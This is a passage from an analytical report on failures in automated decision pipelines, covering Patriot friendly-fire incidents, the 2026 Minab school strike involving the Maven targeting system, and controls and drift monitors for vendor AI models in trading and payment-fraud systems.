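Yet testing had revealed some of the problems. The task force found that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, who explained that the Pentagon did not give identification systems the importance it gave expensive, prominent programmes. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, writes that operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

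Hawley and Ding disagree about how avoidable the accidents were. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when many parts of a system interact in unexpected ways. Ding accepts this for the ghost tracks but argues that most of the identification problems were well known. He blames the way the Army bought its software, in which contractors settled the design early and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changes had become too expensive.

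Ding's argument is the stronger one on the classification criteria and Mode 4. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, which supports Ding's view. But involving soldiers earlier in the design would not have gotten the battery its communications equipment on time or loaded its Mode 1 codes. Those failures were specific to one deployment, and only a check of the battery as deployed in Kuwait would have found them.

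### What the crew's approval added

A person who approves a launch can catch the system's mistakes only by using information or judgement that the system lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either. They saw a symbol that the software had chosen and an IFF result that it had already taken into account. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and neglected false alarms and the particular weapons Iraq had.

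The RAF inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not tell whether the system had detected a real anti-radiation missile. If it had, waiting would have been dangerous because the missile would have been aimed at their own radar.

Outside information sometimes did reach the operators. A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs, a reporter who was in a command post as operators stared at their screens. A technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Riggs said that the system had been showing missiles that did not exist and labelling friendly aircraft as missiles.

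The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over at once when it is wrong. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American rules already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined the term and officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

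The two positions are compatible if crews get the means to use greater control. They need a second source of identification, a picture of the airspace from other radars, practice with false alarms and enough time to use them. There may not be enough time against ballistic missiles, and Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation.

### Repairs after the war

The quickest and bluntest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so Hawley thinks the restriction took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so its effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

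The task force recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air defence systems, and changing Patriot's software, displays and training. The RAF inquiry made 12 recommendations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

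Hawley gives the fullest account of the US Army's response. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Mistakes like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

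## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and American military databases apparently still listed it as part of the base.

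Unlike Knight's router and the Patriot batteries, the pipeline behind the Iran campaign contained AI. The AI was part of the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets and plan strikes. How much the AI contributed to the strike on the school is disputed, and the evidence is poorer than in the two earlier cases. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late September, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

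### Maven as a decision pipeline

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, has since grown into a platform that connects many components with different owners.

Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports, and vision models mark possible targets in the images. Maven also draws on target databases, in which intelligence agencies record where a site is, what it is used for and how they know. Users see all this on one map. They can query or summarize the material with a language model, which press reports identified as Anthropic's Claude during the Iran campaign. Workflow software passes a proposed target from analysts to weapons planners, lawyers and finally a commander, who approves or refuses the strike.

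Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases on its own. An analyst using Maven might therefore notice that an entry is wrong, but everyone else who relies on the database would still get the uncorrected version. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 20,000 in spring 2025, so one bad entry can reach many people.

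American forces hit roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared most of the list beforehand, so this rate does not show how much time they had to review each target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Some of the intelligence on file was several years old.

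At this scale, even very good records lead to mistakes. If 99.9% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are correct, one is wrong, and if 99% are correct, ten are wrong. Rechecking them all would be laborious but possible. At two hours per target, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The real task was larger, because analysts also had to review sites that commanders never chose to strike.

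### A school beside a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 showed the school building and the base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) in one compound. Images from 2016, about ten years before the strike, showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN.

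Recent evidence of the school was easy to find. A Reuters visual investigation, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had been visible on the internet for years. A brightly painted wall separated it from the base.

The most detailed public account of the strike comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported in September. It placed the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. After the first exploded on the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Weapons specialists identified the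 munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". If so, the missiles correctly flew to the coordinates someone had given them. If a missile had strayed or narrowly missed the base, the investigation would have had to start with the weapon.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, and on 9 March he suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. No American official offered evidence that it did. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility.

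### The death toll

Minab's prosecutor put the number of dead at 156. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) breaks this down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that the UN mission also put the death toll at at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Since those figures match the prosecutor's, the mission may have relied on his count.

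Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Shalev also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead and identified 123 of them as children.

Iranian state media gave a much higher toll of 182 people (168 children and 14 adults). This may be a misunderstanding, because in March the legal scholar Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, gave 168 as the total number of deaths. Foreign reporters had little chance to check. AFP reported on 9 March, in *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026), that it had been unable to reach the site. The figures of 156 and 157 have the best support.

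### How the old record could have passed every stage

Nobody has published the file on this target, so any account of how it passed through the pipeline is partly a reconstruction. The starting point, outdated information about the site, is fairly well established. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Bloomberg reported that American databases still identified the location as an IRGC facility. The Intercept (2026) quotes an official who said that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

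The entry was probably correct when someone first made it. Software that later copied its coordinates and label onto a map would have copied them accurately. A vision model looking for buildings would have found one in the right place, but a roof seen from above reveals little about who is underneath. If an analyst asked the language model for a summary, it could have summarised the file faithfully and still misled the analyst by leaving out the dates of the evidence. No published evidence shows that this happened at Minab, but dates are easy to omit when shortening a long file to a few lines.

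The estimate of civilian harm should have been a separate safeguard, but it depends on what each building is used for and who is likely to be inside. If the specialist took the building's use from the same database, the calculation would have assumed military staff where there were children. The wrong entry would then have made the building look like a lawful target and the expected civilian deaths look low. This would be a common-cause failure, much like the Tornado's silent IFF equipment.

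A lawyer who received this file would have seen an enemy naval facility with few civilians nearby. The commander would have seen the same, plus the approval of everyone earlier in the chain. The target might by then have had half a dozen approvals, all based on one observation from about 2013.

The check after a strike can have the same weakness. The American military assesses bomb damage in three phases. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Answering them verifies the strike against its specification. The Minab strike met its specification, but the specification was wrong. The early phases also indicated within a week that American forces had hit a school. The third phase, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence,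 comes much closer to validation, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

### What officials said in March, July and September

The first explanations came out on 11 March. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Two sources also gave Reuters (2026) the explanation about outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) wrote that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

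Later in March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people had made mistakes throughout the targeting chain. According to Newser's summary of their account, analysts missed small but important changes in satellite images of the compound, and either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases.

The four March reports agree, but they are not independent. All rely on anonymous sources, several of whom were describing the same unfinished inquiry, and some sources may have spoken to more than one newspaper. Officials also had only a week or two to examine how the software had been used.

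In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Two of them said the motive was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, while Cohen refers to warnings in critical databases. Neither account establishes whether this software was Maven. A source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. If so, the tool and the database lacked a connection, much as Knight's router did in 2012.

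In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, and Erfan (2026) summarised its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Officials involved in the review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts in the office responsible for protecting civilians, and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline goes further than his summary, which lists AI as only one of four causes, and the Pentagon has not officially assigned blame.

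The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the report. The mission had interviews, images and weapons analysis, but Washington did not answer its requests for information. The mission's finding about the physical attack is therefore stronger than its finding about what commanders knew, which it had to infer without their records.

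Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. The officials who told American newspapers about old coordinates did not mention this intelligence. If the mission is correct, someone had recently received new intelligence about the compound, so an old database entry cannot be the whole explanation.

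### AI, the database or the commanders

If the entry was more than ten years old, as The New Arab infers, it was older than Project Maven, so no Maven model could have made the original mistake of taking the school for a military building. A model might still have repeated the mistake or failed to catch it.

A model could also have affected how much attention the target received. Suppose software ranks 1,000 possible targets and staff have time to examine 200 of them closely. The ranking then determines which files get a proper review, even though a person approves every strike. The Pentagon's statement that Maven does not select targets does not rule this out.

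"Overreliance on AI" could mean several things. Researchers on automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An analyst who accepted a model's output identifying the building as military would have made an error of commission. One who skipped the newest satellite images, assuming that Maven would have flagged any change, would have made an error of omission. Erfan writes that the military relied on the AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours, which fits omission better, but he gives no example of an output that misled someone.

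CNN's account seems to suggest the opposite. If commanders bypassed the warnings, they trusted the software too little, or at least found it inconvenient. Both accounts can still be true, because staff may have trusted Maven's picture of the compound while their superiors dismissed automatic alerts about the age of the data. People often rely on a system's main output but treat its warnings as an obstacle, particularly if the warnings appear constantly.

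The usefulness of these warnings depended heavily on how often they appeared. A warning based only on age appears on every old file, including files on airfields and harbours that have not moved for decades. If nine in ten targets with warnings were still valid, staff would have learned that the warnings rarely mattered. Knight's employees may have learned the same about their emails. A warning that a wall and a new entrance had appeared at this site would have been far more useful, and according to CNN's source, a tool had detected those changes.

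The database error is the best-supported explanation. The accounts from March, July and September all include it, and it matches publicly visible satellite images. But it does not explain the strike by itself, because large databases always contain old entries, and the later stages exist partly to catch them. The decision to skip the rechecks would explain why those stages missed the error, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from a few anonymous people who may have wanted to shift blame from analysts to commanders.

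Most likely, an old entry started the failure and a hurried, understaffed review missed it. AI may have weakened the review by letting planners prepare more targets than the staff could properly examine, or by making the files look more thoroughly checked than they were. An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which also makes a single cause unlikely.

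### Records that would settle the dispute

Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". But much of the uncertainty concerns facts that computers usually log. Boothby proposed questions for the investigators in March, and Amnesty International asked them to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to choosing targets and taking precautions. Investigators could answer most of the open questions from the following records, if the military kept them.

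| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Edit history of the database entry | When someone last reviewed the building's use, and from which images |
| Output of the separate surveillance tool | When it detected the changes, and who received the result |
| Maven's logs for this target | Whether a model proposed, ranked or summarised it, and which version of the model |
| Log of warnings | How many warnings appeared, who dismissed them, and whether they did so one at a time or all together |
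| Target file as the commander saw it | Whether the age of the intelligence and any warning were visible |
| Civilian harm estimate | Where the specialist got the building's use and the number of people inside |
| Staff schedules and review times | How many people examined the target, and for how long |

The warning log would probably be the most informative record. If a commander saw a warning about this building and waived it, that decision was the main cause. If someone switched off the warnings for the whole list, the commander who approved the strike may never have known about them. If the log contains thousands of alerts a day, much of the fault lies in their design.

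To identify AI as a cause, investigators would need logs showing that a model had changed something about this target, such as its rank or the description that reviewers read. Evidence that a model was involved would not be enough, because almost every target in the campaign probably passed through Maven in some form, including the hundreds of correct ones. Investigators could also repeat the review with two groups of analysts, giving both the original file and the same time limit but only one group Maven's AI functions. Both groups would also get files on other sites, some of them out of date, to hide which case was under study. If the analysts with AI missed more of the outdated files, overreliance would be a well-supported cause. If both groups missed them equally often, the time limit or the data would be a better explanation.

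Investigators may already have some of this evidence. A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. Cohen reports that Central Command then kept the report and let only a handful of officers see the interviews. More than four months after the strike, about two dozen Democratic senators complained that they had not received the findings. An official attributed the delay to a need for further examination.

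Accounts also differ on why the third phase of the damage assessment is missing. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which normally carries it out, had not received a request by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. The American official gave the more ordinary explanation that the Pentagon wanted an investigation independent of every agency with a role in the strike. That is a reasonable aim, especially if a defence agency supplied the old coordinates, but it does not explain why officers still planning strikes on Iran could not see what the investigators had learned.

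### Using AI to recheck the intelligence

The Yeshiva World, summarising Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened the reviews that planned targets undergo before commanders authorise strikes.

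How independent a check this gives the military depends mostly on what the AI reads. Even a capable model will tend to reach the old conclusion if it rereads the database entry and the images behind it. The Minab entry was probably consistent with its own evidence. The open-source material is more promising, because the school's website had no connection with the American database. New satellite images would also help if the model examines them before reading the database label. A reviewer told that a building is a barracks may mistake a playground for a parade ground, and a model given the same label can make a similar mistake.

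Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and that an AI check with recent evidence on every target catches nine of them. If recent evidence exists for only half of the targets, and the model just rereads the old file for the rest and finds no error, the check will catch 4.5 outdated targets on average and miss 5.5. In both cases the output will show that all 1,000 targets were checked, so the commander needs to know which ones the model compared with recent evidence.

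False alarms would limit even the better version. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 990 valid targets, it produces about 50 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is correct. Analysts would have to examine nearly 60 targets instead of 1,000, which would still take time. If the same commanders are equally rushed at the start of a war, they may bypass these alarms too. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worry about deadly errors from old or incorrect intelligence.

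The Pentagon could make the recheck harder to bypass by having the software hold back any target whose evidence is too old until a named analyst confirms it from recent images. This would resemble the hard trading limits that Knight lacked. It would also delay some valid strikes, and commanders would argue about the cut-off, as brokers do about theirs. The exact cut-off would hardly have mattered for Minab. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, so even a five-year limit would have stopped the strike if the file's evidence dated from before the change. But the limit depends on analysts checking the images carefully. Semafor's sources said that analysts had missed the changes in satellite images, and an analyst who missed the wall in a recent image and confirmed the target would have made the old record look up to date.

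## Trading and fraud pipelines built on vendors' models

When a financial firm builds a pipeline around a vendor's model, the vendor can change the firm's trades or payment decisions by updating the model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examines this problem in two kinds of pipeline and proposes controls, including a mathematical test for drift.

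Aldridge and Krawciw work in this business and list affiliations with the Risk AI Center and two firms, AbleAlpha and AbleMarkets. They may therefore benefit if others adopt such controls, though they declare no competing interests. Their survey evidence is weak. In a LinkedIn poll in May 2026, 88% of the finance professionals who responded said they had no working governance framework for AI agents. The respondents selected themselves, and Aldridge and Krawciw do not say how many there were. They argue that the true figure is probably higher, because people who follow AI closely are more likely to respond. But people who are unhappy with their firm's governance may also be more likely to respond, which would make the true figure lower.

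Regulatory filings are better evidence. Among 100 of the largest American money managers, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some of the others may have a policy they did not disclose.

### A news strategy and a payment-fraud chain

*The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the trading pipeline. A language model turns each news article into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in the main version) that represents its meaning. The pipeline averages the embeddings of all the articles about a company in a month. A regression then removes the part predictable from the company's industry and 132 standard characteristics of its shares, which is about 10% of the variation. The last stage uses the remainder to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against.

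On US data from 1996 to 2022, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio (the return above the risk-free rate, divided by the return's volatility) of 3.1. The best of the established strategies that Didisheim and colleagues compared it with reached 1.4.

Aldridge and Krawciw call the strategy "currently deployed", but the published evidence is a backtest, a simulation on past data. They also ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, so no vendor could have updated it. The example is still useful because a firm that bought its embeddings from a vendor would have the same chain of stages but would not control the embedding stage.

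Changing the embedding model from BERT, a small model from 2018, to the largest version of Llama 3 raised the backtest's Sharpe ratio from 1.5 to 4.1. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that a vendor's upgrade could change a strategy's returns even if no component is broken.

*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the size of that difference. The paper rebuilt the strategy with a different news source and found that Llama-2's advantage over an older model, RoBERTa, was concentrated in lasting information about each company. Most of that advantage disappeared from 2021, shortly before Llama-2's training data ended, so part of it may have come from what the model learned in training about the companies' later performance, which would not help in live trading. The paper also found that the embeddings did worse over the following day than a much simpler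 forecast, the average past return after each type of event (such as an analyst's downgrade). A firm could run this forecast alongside a vendor's embeddings as a simple check, since an update to the embeddings would not affect it.

The payment-fraud chain has more vendors. One stage collects data on the payment and the customer's device. An identity vendor checks documents or biometrics, a second vendor judges whether the device is familiar, and another stage compares names with sanctions lists. A fraud model combines the results into a score, and a final stage approves, declines or holds the payment. Some banks also use a language model to summarise suspicious cases for staff. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that mistakes are harder to reverse in payments than in trading. A firm can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, but a customer whose card failed at the till has already been harmed.

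### How an update gets past every component's monitor

Suppose a bank declines a payment only when the identity check and the device check both flag it. Each check flags 10% of legitimate customers, for unrelated reasons, so the bank wrongly declines 10% × 10% = 1% of them. The device vendor then updates its product to use the same address records as the identity vendor. The device check still flags 10% of legitimate customers, but the identity check now flags half of them too, so the bank's false declines rise from 1% to 5%.

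A monitor on either component would show 10% before and after the update. The device check may even have improved at finding fraud. Only the overlap between the two checks has changed, and neither vendor can observe it.

The bank would probably notice a fivefold increase in false declines, if only from complaints. Aldridge and Krawciw simulate a less noticeable case, in which a retrained fraud model overestimates the risk of a group that makes up 30% of customers. Staff adjust the threshold to keep total declines at 12.5%, a common step after retraining, and fraud losses hardly change. But among legitimate customers in that group, false declines rise from 11% to 25%, while among everyone else they fall from 11% to 5%. The overall false-decline rate stays at about 11%. If the group largely coincides with an ethnic minority, the bank may be breaking discrimination law even though its usual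 figures look normal.

An ordinary code change had this kind of effect at Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, which sell lenders credit scores and the data behind them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with Equifax, the company changed the code on its scoring server on 17 March 2022. The server then calculated some attributes, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment, from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas such as FICO's processed these wrong inputs as designed. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

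The CFPB says the error lasted until 8 April, while Equifax says it fixed the problem on 6 April. Equifax also said that the "vast majority" of scores did not shift (Singhal 2022, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*). If so, a lender that monitored only its average score may have seen nothing unusual, though the order does not cover what lenders' monitors showed. A trade publication first reported the error in May, according to Money's *Credit Score Snafu*. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, issued its notice on 1 June, about eight weeks after the fix, according to CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association.

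### Four layers of control

Aldridge and Krawciw argue that conventional model validation, which supervisors' guidance requires of banks, assumes that a model stays much the same between reviews. They propose four layers of control for systems that keep changing.

| Layer | What it covers | In trading | In payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The goal that the system pursues | Independent review of the objective | Agreed costs for missed fraud and false declines |
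| Engineering | Behaviour in use | Drift monitor and automatic stop | Human review of uncertain cases and caps on what an agent may do |
| Composition | Connections between components | Record of the embedding model's version | List of data that vendors may not receive |
| Systemic | Dependence shared with other firms | Disclosure of common news feeds and models | Disclosure of shared fraud databases |

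The policy layer matters because the costs a bank assigns to its mistakes determine whom it declines. Suppose that a missed fraud costs 10 units and a false decline costs 1. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, declining it is cheaper when

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

Banks measure fraud losses directly, but they can easily underestimate the cost of losing an annoyed customer to a competitor. If a false decline really costs 3 units, the threshold should be 3/13, or about 23%. A bank with a 9% threshold would then decline every payment with a fraud probability between 9% and 23%, even though approving it would be cheaper. The model would still pass verification, because it would meet a specification that was itself wrong.

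In the engineering layer, the automatic stop relies on signals from inside the model, such as how unusual a payment looks compared with validated data. The published fraud score would be a poor trigger because fraudsters can vary their payments and learn how the score changes. When the internal signal is weak, the payment goes to a person, because declining it automatically would bring back the false declines. Agents that can grant refunds or change credit limits also have a cap on each action and on the total over a period. These caps resemble the hard limits that Knight lacked, and they work even when the agent is confidently wrong.

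### Version records, interface contracts and joint samples

The composition layer deals most directly with vendors' updates. Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to test the pipeline by attacking it at the input and checking the final decision. They also want one named person to be responsible for the whole chain, separately from whoever manages each vendor.

For these pipelines, version attestation is a log of the vendor's model identifier and version for every output the pipeline uses. If declined transactions jump one afternoon and the log shows that the model version changed at about the same time, staff can investigate the new version first. Without the log, they may blame a new type of fraud. But the log records only what the vendor reports, and Abraham and Bucknall found that providers of hosted models give outsiders no way to confirm it. Cryptographic attestation aims to make that confirmation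 possible. The log also has to cover enough of the vendor's system. At Equifax, a log of the scoring formula's version would have shown no change, because the error was in the code that prepared the formula's inputs.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) of IBM ran financial tasks repeatedly on five language models. Two small models gave identical outputs every time at the setting meant to remove randomness. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time, although the wide margin of error (3.5% to 36%) indicates a small test. A bank that compares such a model before and after an update needs to run each version several times, or it may mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the update.

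An interface contract specifies what one stage may send to another. Aldridge and Krawciw focus on data that should never leave the bank, such as full card numbers, government identity numbers and biometric templates. In their example, a language model that summarises fraud cases should receive only a transaction number and a risk score. A later software change also sends it the full case notes, one of which contains an account number typed into a free-text field. Both components work as intended, but the bank has passed protected data to an outside company. If the contract lists the forbidden fields, software can check every message for them, though a number in free text is harder to detect than one in its own field.

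Contracts could also specify what the data means. If Equifax's contracts had required each attribute to be current on the day of the request, a lender could have tested this every morning with a few dummy files whose correct attributes it knew.

Joint-output sampling means recording every stage's result for the same payment and examining the combinations. In the earlier example, a daily sample of 500 legitimate payments would contain about 5 with both flags before the update and 25 after it. Chance would usually move the count of 5 by only two or three, so the change would be obvious on the first day. A smaller rise in the overlap, from 1% to 1.5%, would increase the expected count only from 5 to 7.5, and the bank would need several weeks of samples or a much larger daily sample to detect it.

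Six stages that each give a yes or no can produce 64 combinations, and a sample of 500 will contain few or no examples of most of the rare ones. Aldridge and Krawciw would sample riskier pipelines more heavily.

### The drift monitor in a simple case

The drift monitor uses a result from a companion paper, *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026). Regret here means the expected extra cost of deciding from an average or a forecast rather than from the true cost.

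Suppose that a trader chooses a position x, where a negative x means selling, and pays

cx + x²/2.

The cost per unit is c, and x²/2 is a penalty for large positions. Setting the derivative c + x to zero gives the best decision, x = −c, with a total cost of −c²/2. (A negative cost is a gain.)

Now let c be 1 or 3 with equal probability. A trader who does not know c in advance uses its mean, 2, and chooses x = −2.

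| True c | Best x | Cost of best x | Cost of x = −2 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −4.5 | −4 | 0.5 |

The expected regret is 0.5. The covariance of cost and best decision is the average product of their deviations from their means. When the cost c is 1 below its mean, the best decision x is 1 above its mean, and when c is 1 above, x is 1 below. The product is −1 in both cases, so the covariance is −1, which is twice the regret in size.

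The factor of two appears because the best decision changes gradually as the cost moves away from its mean. Halfway from 2 to 3, the best decision has moved only half a unit. Averaged over the whole path, the decision has moved half its final distance, whereas the covariance uses the full distance.

In general, let μ be the mean cost, x*(c) the best decision at cost c, and c_s = μ + s(c − μ) the cost after a fraction s of its movement away from the mean. Aldridge proves that

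Regret = −∫₀¹ [Cov(c_s, x*(c_s)) / s] ds.

In the example, the covariance at s is −s². Dividing by s and changing the sign leaves s, and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is ½.

The identity holds for any decision, whether yes-or-no or gradual, that minimises a cost proportional to c plus terms that do not depend on c. Regret never exceeds the size of the covariance. It is exactly half the covariance when the best decision is a straight-line function of cost, as in the standard method for dividing a fixed budget among shares. This exact relationship can fail if short selling is banned, because the decision stops responding to cost once a holding reaches zero.

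The decision to approve or decline a payment is not linear in its cost either. Suppose an option costs −5 or 1 with equal probability, and the firm must take it or leave it. The mean cost is −2, so a firm that acts on the mean takes the option. Half the time the cost turns out to be 1, and the firm loses 1 compared with deciding on the true cost, so its average regret is 0.5. The covariance between the true cost and the best decision has size 1.5, so estimating regret as half the covariance would give 0.75, which is 50% too high.

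### What data the monitor needs

Aldridge and Krawciw describe two main versions. The passive version uses only a record of costs and decisions. The replay version reruns the decision stage on altered costs while holding all other inputs fixed. It needs permission to query the vendor's system, which Aldridge and Krawciw would write into the contract, but no access to the model's weights. Replay takes at least as much computing as solving each case again in the ordinary way. Aldridge presents the identity mainly as an explanation of where regret comes from.

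They also go too far in saying that the passive covariance is always an upper bound on regret and that a firm can calculate it for any vendor's strategy from the first day. The proof concerns the best decisions at each true cost, but a live system often has to decide before it knows the cost. The trader in the example always chooses −2, so the recorded covariance is zero, although the regret is 0.5. For systems like this, the passive covariance measures how strongly decisions react to costs. A sudden change in it is worth investigating, but the covariance does not put an upper bound on the firm's losses.

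For the news strategy, the firm owns the last stage and can calculate regret without the vendor. If the trader in the simple case acts on a forecast f instead of the mean, the regret is (c − f)²/2, half the squared forecasting error. A vendor's update that makes the forecasts worse will therefore increase regret.

Share returns are so unpredictable that the increase in forecast error could take years to detect. If the forecasts explain 1% of the variation in monthly returns and an update makes them worthless, the average squared error rises by only about 1%. To distinguish this from chance, the firm would need roughly 80,000 monthly returns on individual shares. Didisheim and colleagues had news on about 2,200 companies in an average month, so collecting that many returns would take about three years. In practice it would take longer, because shares tend to move together. A much quicker test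 is to run the old and new embeddings on the same articles and compare the trades they lead to. This requires a copy of the old model, which a firm can keep if the weights are open but may not be able to get from a hosting company.

### What the simulations caught and what they left out

Aldridge and Krawciw tested the monitor only on synthetic data. In the trading simulation, a policy began reacting six times as strongly to costs at period 300 of 500. The replay monitor raised an alarm after 7 periods and the passive one after 55. In 810 further runs with varied settings, the replay monitor detected every change, while the passive one detected nearly all of them but took about three times as long.

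The fraud simulation used the model that began declining too many customers from one group. Over the next 200 batches of 1,000 payments, regret, total declines and fraud losses never triggered an alarm. The ratio of regret to covariance triggered one after 13 batches, when it had fallen from about 0.77 to 0.75. This ratio is high when most mistakes are near the decision threshold, and it falls when the model becomes confidently wrong. Over 810 runs with varied settings, the ratio detected 79% of the changes. In one set of runs with a weaker change and a stricter alarm threshold, it detected only 43%.

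Every simulated change was sudden, so the results do not show how well the monitor would detect slow drift. The fraud version also requires data on which payments were fraudulent. Aldridge and Krawciw expect customers' disputes to provide this data within weeks, but the harm in their example consists of declined payments, which produce no disputes. The simulation's data includes whether those payments were fraudulent. To find out, a real bank would have to approve a random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline.

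The monitor also compares a system with its behavior when it was validated, so it misses faults that were there from the start. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy page contradicted this, and a Canadian tribunal awarded him $812.02. The chatbot had probably given this answer since its launch, so a drift monitor would have detected no change. The monitor would also miss the account number in the case notes, because the leak changed no decision. Any error in the costs that the bank assigned to false declines carries over to the monitor.

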